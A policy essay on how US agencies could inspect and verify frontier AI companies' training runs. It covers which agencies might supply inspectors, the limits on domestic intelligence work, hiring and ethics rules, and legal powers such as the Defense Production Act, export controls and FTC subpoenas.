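The treaty later failed over a missile that the monitors at Votkinsk could not have detected, however well they did their job. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation. By the American account, Russia began developing the missile in the mid-2000s, after the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. A different organisation in a different city had designed it. American intelligence agencies found it by means other than inspection.

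### What carries over to training runs

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, looked for the conditions that make such systems work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven American regimes that make companies follow security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified four elements that an effective regime needs:

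- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it;
- clear requirements;
- a way to verify that companies meet them;
- penalties or lost benefits for those that don't.

They found that fewer companies comply and gaps appear more often when one element is weak. The cases above fit this fairly well. Davis-Besse had clear requirements but weak verification. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors verified a great deal but enforced too little. Requirements can also lapse suddenly, as they did in July 2023, when Congress let the law behind the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expire and the programme's inspections stopped.

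Mitch and colleagues sketch four approaches for AI developers, ranging from mandatory standards to self-regulation. Only the mandatory version has in-person inspections. Developers would start by registering their models, and the regime would also include quarterly risk reports, government attempts to break into developers' systems, and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers rate it highest for security and compliance, but also most burdensome for industry. Those ratings are expert judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, and they concern protection against theft and misuse, but verifying training runs would require most of the same measures. The embedded pilots have made a good start on verification, but they have no common requirements, and no outsider can penalise a company that keeps an evaluator out.

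Some features of the older systems could work at an AI company almost unchanged. An inspection rule could copy the NRC's wording on access and its protection for workers who speak up. Resident inspectors could monitor the job queue, and specialists could visit to re-run training jobs, as metallurgists visit reactors.

Gate monitoring would work for chips but not for models. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs well over a tonne and has to arrive by truck, so monitors at a data centre's loading dock could count what goes in and out, much as they did at Votkinsk. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, so an employee could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. The model may also never leave the data centre, since the company can use it there.

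The biggest difference between a reactor and a training job is how quickly they change. A reactor stays the same from one year to the next unless its owner changes it under the regulator's rules, so an inspector can compare it with its approved design. The hole at Davis-Besse grew over several years and was still there when someone finally looked. A training job can start on Monday with one set of data, switch to another on Tuesday and finish on Wednesday. If an inspector visits once a year on a random day, a three-day job has less than a 1% chance of being under way during the visit. Once the job ends, its only traces are files, which the company can delete.

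Slow corrosion gives reactor inspectors time to find a problem, and a duty to keep records would give AI inspectors some of the same advantage. AI inspectors might even be better off in one respect, because a cluster produces a far more detailed record of its work than a reactor lid does of its condition. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had to infer a hidden problem from rust on a filter, whereas an AI inspector could look up which chips were busy at any minute of the previous year.

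## Which agencies could send staff, and the limits on domestic intelligence work

An official checking which chips were in use last March must be able to read a cluster's logs, be trusted with the company's secrets, and work for an agency that has a lawful reason to ask. No federal agency is well placed to meet all three requirements. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, knows a lot about training but is tiny. The intelligence agencies have far more money and thousands of cleared staff, but the law directs most of them to focus on foreigners.

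### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Knowledge of AI training | Security clearances | Dealings with AI companies | Does its mission cover checking a domestic training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong, in a small team | Some staff | Tests models under voluntary agreements | The closest fit, but no statute sets out its duties |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Strong on computing and security | Nearly all staff | Uses models, runs the classified cyber tests, helps with security | Only the hacking ability of models |
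| FBI | Mostly cybercrime and espionage | All staff | Investigates attacks and spying | Only if it suspects a crime or a foreign threat |
| CIA | Some, aimed at foreign AI | All staff | Buys technology | No |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Little of its own | Nearly all staff | Through the White House task force | No, it coordinates other agencies |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Good on chips, limited on training | Some staff | Export controls | Partly, where chips or exports are involved |
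| Energy Department laboratories | Strong on supercomputers | Many staff | Computing partnerships, nuclear-risk tests | Only in support of another agency |
| White House staff | A few specialists | Many staff | Frequent, mostly with executives | No, they make policy |

CAISI has the most relevant experience. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies never released. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at only about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

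The centre is also politically weak. In April the White House removed the centre's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. It still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An inspector from CAISI might understand a company's training well but have nobody senior to report a problem to.

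The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, a budget it had earlier paired with a staff of 184. It also wants to let CAISI "forward deploy" staff into the leading companies, which would be close to a civilian version of resident inspection. The aim is for the government to know more about the companies' major research projects and the models they use internally.

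At $84 million for 184 people, each employee costs about $457,000 a year, including computing and overheads. At that rate, five inspectors at each of six companies would cost nearly $14 million a year, almost all of CAISI's current funding. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million, but the AI Security and Innovation Act, which had advanced further by the summer, would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million.

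The institute's plan would let the centre advise companies and contract with them, for example by subsidising computing for their safety teams. This is a drawback for verification, because staff who depend on a company's goodwill for joint research may be reluctant to accuse it of hiding a training run. A separate inspection team within the centre would probably help.

BIS, another part of the Commerce Department, has underrated experience with inspections. Its staff escort international inspectors who visit American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and help the plants' owners protect trade secrets. BIS also wrote the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on training runs. But it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff in 2025, and they are already busy with export controls.

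The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so their engineers know what a scheduler log should look like. Nearly all of these engineers work for contractors, so they could advise an inspector, but a federal employee would have to make the official findings.

White House staff are the least suitable because they turn over quickly, although they have the president's attention. The technology adviser David Sacks left earlier in 2026, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. The Office of the National Cyber Director was losing policy staff at about the same time and had a serious morale problem, according to GovExec (2026).

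### What the NSA wants from the companies

The NSA has the strongest claim among the intelligence agencies. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model to test classified networks. None of these would let the NSA see what else the company was training.

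The NSA has one power even over companies that haven't joined the voluntary programme. Under the June order, it can use secret tests to classify their models as "covered frontier models". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA still can't test an undisclosed model until the company hands it over.

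The NSA is also a customer. It has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A company might reasonably wonder whether an NSA inspector had come to check its list of training runs or to look for models the agency might request.

A lack of money wouldn't keep the intelligence agencies from sending staff. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2026, more than 5,000 times CAISI's funding. The NSA's share and the size of its workforce are secret.

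### The domestic limits

The National Security Act of 1947 sets the clearest limit. It allows the CIA director to collect intelligence but gives him "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The CIA therefore cannot demand a company's records or act as a domestic security service. A CIA officer can openly talk to a willing American company about foreign technology. The Act doesn't define "internal security functions", but an officer who checked whether that company was telling the U.S. government the truth about its own research would come very close to violating this limit, and might violate it.

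Most of the other limits come from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President Bush last amended substantially in 2008. It protects "US persons", which include citizens, permanent residents and any company incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore US persons, like their American employees.

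Section 2.3 of the order lets intelligence agencies collect information about US persons only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. The permitted categories include information collected with the person's consent and foreign intelligence, which means information about foreign governments, organisations and people. Inside the country, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about the "domestic activities of United States persons". A training run by an American company in Ohio looks like such an activity. Some of the researchers may be foreign nationals without this protection, but the run is still the company's activity.

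Section 2.9 of the order normally requires anyone who takes part in an American organisation on behalf of an intelligence agency to disclose the connection to the appropriate people there. The order allows exceptions under approved procedures when secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose. Even then, the person may not try to influence the organisation, except in an FBI investigation or where the members are mainly foreigners acting for a foreign power. The rule dates from the 1970s, after investigators found that the CIA and the Army had infiltrated domestic political groups.

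The FBI is different because it is both a police force and an intelligence agency. Its agents may investigate Americans at home, and they take the lead in catching foreign spies there. But they need an authorised purpose to investigate, such as preventing a crime or countering a threat to national security. No federal law currently requires companies to report training runs, so failing to report one is not by itself a federal crime. A company that knowingly gave the government a false list of its training runs might be committing a crime, because lying to federal officials about something that matters to their work is illegal. Asking companies for a signed declaration could therefore give the FBI a role it lacks today.

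Some of these limits are firmer than others. A president can't repeal the CIA provision in the National Security Act, but he can amend Executive Order 12333 at any time. He may not have to do so openly. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president can depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. A company that relies on the order's protections might not know they had changed.

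### Open inspection, security help and spying

Whether an intelligence officer may enter an AI company depends a great deal on what the officer is there to do.

Suppose an NSA engineer visits OpenAI, which has agreed to let her read its scheduler log. She has disclosed her affiliation, so she complies with section 2.9, and the company's consent satisfies the rule on collecting information about it. But under the Defense Department's procedures, which cover the NSA, she must also show that the information is necessary for a mission assigned to her agency. The NSA's main missions are foreign signals intelligence and the protection of sensitive government networks, and the June order adds judging how well models can hack. She could probably examine a new model for that purpose. Certifying that the company has only three training runs would be harder to justify, unless the president gave her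 agency that task.

The government already has a policy of helping AI companies with security. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense and Energy departments 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. Officials may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, join exercises in attacking AI systems, and strengthen data centre security. The memorandum also mentions distillation, which GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes as querying one model repeatedly to build another that imitates it.

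Companies would benefit from the help. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American counter-espionage had not kept up with China's efforts. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House has not set up a dedicated counter-espionage framework for AI, as it has for quantum technology. The NSA has since begun working with AI companies to counter foreign spying, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency would not say whether it had also asked them to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as earlier reports suggested. If it did, it would find it as hard as anyone else to confirm that the work had stopped.

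Officials doing security work can come across evidence that an inspector would want. An FBI agent looking for a spy might read cluster logs to trace a suspicious file transfer and notice a large job that the company has never mentioned. If the agent told the officials who oversee the company, every AI company would have a reason to hesitate before reporting the next theft to the FBI. A written rule about what security staff may pass on would protect both security work and inspections, but it would sometimes prevent officials from using what the government already knew.

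Covert collection on the company would be much harder to justify. The NSA could not intercept a company's messages just to count its training runs, because it would be seeking domestic information about a US person. The FBI would need an investigation with a proper purpose, and for secret national-security surveillance it would normally need a court to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. If, for example, a Chinese intelligence service had recruited one of the company's engineers, the FBI could investigate the engineer and the foreign service, but this would not give it general authority to audit the company's chips.

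NSPM-11 prohibits the national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

Checking a training run therefore looks like ordinary regulatory inspection, done openly and either with consent or under a statute. It is closer to the work of a nuclear plant's resident inspector than to spying, even if the inspector used to work for the NSA. That favours having a civilian agency lead. The NSA could still contribute, because section 2.6 of Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to lend expert staff to other departments if the lending agency's general counsel approves each case.

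The government could also use contracts to learn about some training. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's "knowledge and approval". A clause of this kind could require a company to report further training of a model it had sold to the military, but it wouldn't cover a new model that the company kept to itself.

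### Finding and placing the people

The simplest way to move existing staff is a detail, in which one federal agency lends an employee to another. An NSA engineer could spend a year at CAISI and would normally work under CAISI's authority while there. The AI company would want a written promise that she wasn't reporting back to the NSA.

Details, or temporary assignments to another agency, are common and can happen quickly. Many of ODNI's staff belong to other agencies, and in June 2026 it sent 45 of them back to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that 206 people from the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026, and that some of them were also detailed to other agencies. But a detail only moves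 people within the government and doesn't give them a right to enter a private company.

Hiring from outside is slower. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, examines the options in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the government could bring in experts during an AI emergency. Each of its three most promising routes has a limitation that matters for inspection:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
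- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from the private sector, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Once CAISI had permanent inspectors, it might not be able to use consultants as extra ones.
- Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the usual competitive hiring, allows a wider range of work. The government has to pay the whole salary, though, and ordinary federal pay stops at just under $200,000.

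Even these faster routes usually take three to six months. LawAI adds that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. If an agency finished hiring someone before the clearance process began, the new inspector might start nine to 18 months after applying. A pretraining run that began on the day of the application could finish long before the inspector started work.

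Some inspectors may not need that clearance. A company's job log is a trade secret but isn't normally classified, so a background check and strict confidentiality rules might be enough for someone who counts chip-hours. The government could require the full clearance only for staff who handle the NSA's classified benchmarks or intelligence about foreign spies. This would also avoid losing good candidates over past drug use, which LawAI thinks is a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

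LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their normal jobs, go through vetting in advance, train together and serve for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. NSPM-11 gave the government's personnel office 120 days to start work on a similar reserve of outside AI experts, and told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for technical staff.

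A reserve would be better suited to a sudden question, such as whether a company has really paused training, than to permanent inspection. LawAI proposes appointing reservists as special government employees, who may normally work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. Two reservists could just about fill one weekday post, but each handover would take time because the incoming reservist would have to learn what had changed in the company's systems.

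### Could an exchange programme do the job?

Congress has created programmes that seem well suited to this purpose. Since 2016 the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has been able to assign its employees to private companies for up to two years at a time, and companies can send employees to the department. A 2019 law set up a similar exchange for the intelligence agencies.

Both programmes require the company and the employee to agree. The defence law also lets either side end an assignment at any time and for any reason. If an NSA employee on exchange at an AI company asked about an unusual job in the queue, the company could lawfully end her assignment the same day, so she would be a weak check on the company.

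The exchange laws do not clearly forbid a company and an agency from agreeing that the visitor will confirm a list of training runs. If they wrote that into the assignment, it would be an inspection by consent, documented as an exchange. If the company instead thought she had come to learn about machine learning, while her agency had told her to count the runs, she might still comply with the letter of section 2.9, because everyone would know that she worked for the NSA. But the company would have consented only to a training placement, not to the collection of its secrets, so the agency would need some other lawful basis for what she sent back.

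Exchanges that bring company staff into government don't solve the problem either. A Google engineer on exchange at the Defense Department could not see trade secrets or other private information of commercial value to Google, which would rule out inspecting Anthropic. The law also bars company staff on exchange from inherently governmental work, which probably includes deciding whether a company has broken a rule.

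Exchanges are better used to prepare future inspectors. A CAISI or NSA employee who had spent a year helping a company run training jobs would be a much better inspector afterwards, preferably at a different company.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who best understand frontier training often own a stake in a frontier company. Federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. 208) bars government employees from taking part in a specific matter that would affect their financial interests, or those of a spouse or an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. Exemptions cover small shareholdings and diversified funds, and agencies can grant waivers.

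An engineer who left OpenAI for CAISI still holding $3 million of OpenAI shares couldn't inspect the company. She might not be able to inspect Anthropic either, if a finding against it would clearly raise the value of her shares. She could sell the shares, and regular government employees can often defer the tax when they sell to avoid a conflict. Special government employees can't, so a reservist needed for six weeks might face a large tax bill. LawAI expects many people to refuse to sell for such a short appointment.

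Even if new officials sell their shares, ethics rules generally keep them away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. There are only six or so leading companies, so these rules could leave an inspector who has relevant experience with few companies to inspect.

The rules on leaving government are weaker. A former inspector may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter she worked on, but the general law doesn't stop her from immediately joining the company's engineering staff. An inspection programme would need its own waiting period, as banking supervisors have. The Trade Secrets Act gives companies some protection against leaks by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority.

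The government's newer talent programmes could make this worse. The June order directs the personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for fixed terms. Its private partners include AI companies that may later hire them. This is a sensible way to recruit programmers, but inspectors shouldn't be hoping for jobs at the companies whose logs they review.

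### What Clayton's chairmanship adds

Jay Clayton's position as chairman of the Super Intelligence Force gives him influence over AI companies, but whether it gives him any new legal power is much less clear. Trump said nothing about the task force's powers when he announced it on social media, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day. GovExec describes the task force's assignment as analysing AI's risks and opportunities and reporting on them.

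As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton sets priorities for the intelligence agencies, oversees their shared budget and has a right to see most of the intelligence they collect. He doesn't run the NSA, the CIA or the FBI from day to day, and the law stops him from ordering national-security wiretaps or searches on his own authority. NSPM-11 focuses his office on foreign AI, and the Institute for Progress also wants the agencies to concentrate on Chinese AI companies and on protecting American ones.

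The chairmanship mostly gives Clayton access and leverage. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) observes that he now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, well outside the usual work of an intelligence chief. He can bring companies and agencies together and tell Trump who isn't cooperating. A chief executive who wants government contracts or export licences would probably agree to talk to him.

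His two roles could also make it unclear which rules apply. If Clayton, as chairman of a White House task force, asked a company for a list of its training runs, he might say he was making policy and not collecting intelligence. But if his staff at ODNI then stored and analysed the list, the procedures for information about US persons should apply to them. Congress seems to have wanted some distance between these jobs. Under the 2004 law that created the post, the director may not be located within the Executive Office of the President.

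The company could still refuse. Clayton can't subpoena its job logs or enter its data centre without its consent, and the president can't give him those powers just by naming him chairman. To go further, he would have to rely on other task force members, such as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, or on departments with their own legal powers.

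## Legal powers to enter, inspect and demand records

Almost every federal arrangement for seeing unreleased AI models has depended on companies agreeing to it. If a company refuses, the government needs a law that compels the company to hand over documents, give testimony or open its premises. Several federal laws do some of this, but only the Defense Production Act comes close to covering a full inspection of a company's training. Most of that Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

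### Consent and contracts

A company can consent to everything an inspector might want. It could sign an agreement that gives inspectors a desk, read-only access to the scheduler log and the right to question engineers, and no court would have to approve it. But the consent must be voluntary. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a woman had not validly consented to a search of her house, because the police had told her they had a warrant. An AI company's consent could also be invalid if an official got it by bluffing about her legal powers.

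A company also can't waive other people's rights. Its records include customers' conversations with its models, and the Stored Communications Act limits what some online services may voluntarily give the government. Nobody has settled whether that Act covers chatbots. An agreement should probably keep customers' conversations away from inspectors, who only need to know how many chip-hours customers used.

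The company can also withdraw. If it left one of today's testing agreements, it would lose some goodwill but break no law. A notice period would help a little. With 90 days' notice, inspectors could still watch all of a ten-week training run that began the day the company gave notice. But if the company locked them out anyway, the government could usually only end the arrangement or sue for breach of contract.

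The government can make disclosure a condition of federal contracts. Standard audit clauses let officials examine a supplier's cost records, but they mostly don't cover commercial products, and agencies would normally buy access to a model as a commercial product. An agency could write a stronger clause that required the company to certify a list of its training runs every quarter. A company that knowingly certified a false list to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. However, a company could avoid the clause by turning down the contract.

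Companies that wanted to accept inspectors together might worry about antitrust law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a partial solution, section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president approve a voluntary agreement among companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under it. Rival AI companies could use such an agreement to admit the same inspectors on the same terms, or to limit the size of their training runs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), section 708 is one of the few parts of the Act that never expire.

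### What section 705 allows

The Act's main power to compel is in section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It allows the president to "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person, and to issue subpoenas, require reports, take sworn testimony and tell companies which records to keep. Presidents have delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, so inspectors could come from BIS, its export-control bureau.

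The text of section 705 covers documents, testimony and premises. It does not mention inspectors who stay permanently, and a court might doubt that Congress meant one inspection to last for years. But Commerce could use the power over reports and record-keeping to require nightly hashes of a company's scheduler logs.

The section also restricts how officials may use these powers:

- The inquiry must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. That includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.
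- The president must issue regulations to ensure that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of each inquiry beforehand, and that no responsible agency already has adequate data.
- A company can keep its original records where they are if it supplies a copy certified under oath.
- Anyone who receives a subpoena may have a lawyer and make a record of their own testimony.

The third limit matters most for checking a log, because the official would start with the company's own copy and want to compare it with the original on site. The limit seems to allow this, since it restricts only where the company has to produce its records.

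Commerce already has some of the necessary procedures, but for another purpose. Title I of the Act lets the government make companies fill defence orders ahead of other customers. The rules for that system (15 CFR part 700) provide for inspection authorisations and let officials ask a court for an inspection warrant if a company refuses access. Commerce would probably need a new regulation before it could send inspectors to check training runs.

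The penalties are light. A company that wilfully disobeys section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual could also go to prison for up to a year. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 chips cost $80,000 an hour, so the maximum fine is less than the cost of eight minutes of a secret run. General federal sentencing law probably raises the maximum for a company to $200,000, the cost of two and a half hours. A court order would be a stronger deterrent. If a company ignores a subpoena, a judge can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Under section 706 the government can also seek an injunction against any violation of the Act, and barring an authorised inspector would presumably count as a violation.

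Section 705 bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the president considers confidential, or for which the company has requested confidential treatment. An official who wilfully breaks this rule risks the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to cooperate. However, the president can lift the protection if he decides that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defence, so an AI company would have to trust him not to lift it for its training methods.

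### The dispute over the 2024 reports

The government has used section 705 of the Defense Production Act only once to demand continuing reports from AI companies. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, relied on section 705 for its reporting requirement, although it named only the Act as a whole. Commerce had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024 but published no details of what it had asked for.

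Some Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists questioned whether this was legal. They argued that the Act is meant to increase production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both arguments dubious, and the wording of section 705 supports that view. The section doesn't require an emergency, and asking a company what it is making doesn't restrict production.

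The institute gave more weight to the history. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994. Those surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, whereas the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives" of people who own and work in businesses. His remark doesn't bind a court, but it suggests how unusual the AI reports were.

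No court has ruled on the dispute. An inspection would probably be harder to defend than the reports were, especially if its stated purpose was AI safety in general. The government would have a stronger case if it tied the inspection to defence, for example by asking how much computing power American companies could make available in a war, or whether a model that the military uses has changed. Judges would also decide for themselves what section 705 means, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

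### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act's main powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December. The Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September contains the extension, which is a clause in a government funding bill. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that it became law on 2 September.

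The administration has kept using the Act since its previous expiry date passed. In October it announced $42 million under the Act for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Section 705 was therefore still in force on 5 December and would expire six days later unless Congress acted again.

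Congress usually renews the Act, and has done so at least 53 times since 1950. But the powers lapsed between October and November 2025, and the two extensions before September's lasted only until January and September 2026. An inspection programme that depended on section 705 could lose its legal basis during a training run.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act might outlive the rest of the Act. It lets the president demand information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". But the Act's general expiry clause doesn't list section 705 among its exceptions, so a court could decide either that the two-year extension survives or that it ends with everything else. Even if it survives, officials could use it only to enforce or administer an Act that had mostly expired. That might let them finish an old investigation, but it would be a poor basis for a new one.

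A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), has been before Congress for most of the year and would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress then chose the short extension. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

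H.R. 7688 would raise section 705's maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also stop the president from using information collected under the section to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning details whose disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Scheduler logs contain little of that beyond the names of the people who submitted jobs, but employees' private messages contain a lot, so inspectors who used section 705 might have to give up searching those messages.

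### Export controls

In June 2026, Commerce showed how quickly it could act against an AI company under a different law. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to suspend access to its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could restore that access only with a licence.

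Just Security, a website on national security law, identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. The act lets Commerce privately inform a company that a particular activity needs a licence. Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter invoked a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies.

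The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after reviewing its national-security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

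Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was valid. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues, more skeptically, that someone can use a model without receiving any controlled technology. BIS itself has said that potential access does not count as a release. Commerce could avoid part of this problem by putting models on its list of controlled items. It did so in January 2025 for the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May before companies had to comply.

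Export controls would help officials find out what is in training mostly by giving them leverage. The June letter concerned two finished models and revealed nothing about the next one. But export law also lets Commerce obtain records, subpoena testimony, inspect controlled items and attach conditions to licences. If foreign engineers needed a licence to work on a training run, Commerce could require regular reports and site visits as a condition. The companies would probably agree because they employ so many foreign engineers. Commerce could not make a company apply for such a licence if its staff and customers were all American.

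### Emergency economic powers

If a president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him investigate and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He can require people to keep records of such transactions, report on them under oath and produce their papers. The law doesn't give officials a right to enter premises.

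The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could reach some training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, based partly on this law, that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their chips, but it never finished the rule. Such a power suits a Chinese company's run in a rented Virginia data centre, but not OpenAI's own run in Texas. The government might point to OpenAI's foreign investors, but that argument would extend an emergency law to a large part of American business. Judges might well resist it, since the Supreme Court refused in February 2026 to read the law broadly enough to cover tariffs.

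### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already demanding records from AI companies. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

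The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can investigate a company's misleading claims about its training. If a company announced a training pause that affected customers' decisions, the FTC would have a fair argument for asking to see the scheduler log. Its argument would be much weaker if the company had said nothing about its training.

The FTC can also require companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used that power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies about their partnerships. It could presumably also ask how much computing power each company uses for training, as long as the study related to competition or consumers.

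The Federal Trade Commission's founding law gives its staff access, at all reasonable times, to the documents of a company under investigation. The Supreme Court read that power narrowly in *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), where the agency wanted to go through two tobacco companies' letters in search of wrongdoing. Justice Holmes called such searches "fishing expeditions" and said the agency needed some reason to think the papers were relevant.

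Settlements may be the FTC's best route to lasting oversight. In privacy cases, companies have often agreed to orders that last 20 years and require an outside assessment every two years. An AI company that settled a case about its safety claims could come under a similar order. But the FTC would first need a case strong enough to make the company settle.

| Power | Documents | Testimony | Premises | Continuous presence |
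|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the company withdraws |
| Section 705 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but probably with a warrant if the company refuses | Not mentioned, though regular reports are possible |
| Export controls | Yes, if they concern controlled items | Yes | To inspect controlled items | Perhaps, as a licence condition |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes, if foreigners have an interest | Reports under oath | No | No, though regular reports are possible |
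| FTC | Yes | Yes | Only to read documents | Only through a settlement |

### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, so it limits how officials carry out an inspection even when a law allows one.

In the leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal workplace-safety inspector needed a warrant to enter part of a business without the owner's consent. The safety law authorised the inspection but did not mention a warrant. The inspector had arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, in September 1975. After learning that nobody had complained about him, the owner refused to let the inspector into the area closed to customers.

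This kind of warrant is fairly easy to get. Without evidence of a crime or even a violation, an inspector can show a judge that she chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and the judge can approve the inspection without telling the owner. For AI companies, a suitable plan might cover every company with more than 50,000 advanced chips, with inspections on four randomly chosen dates a year. The inspections would still be a surprise, and officials could not target only companies that had displeased the White House.

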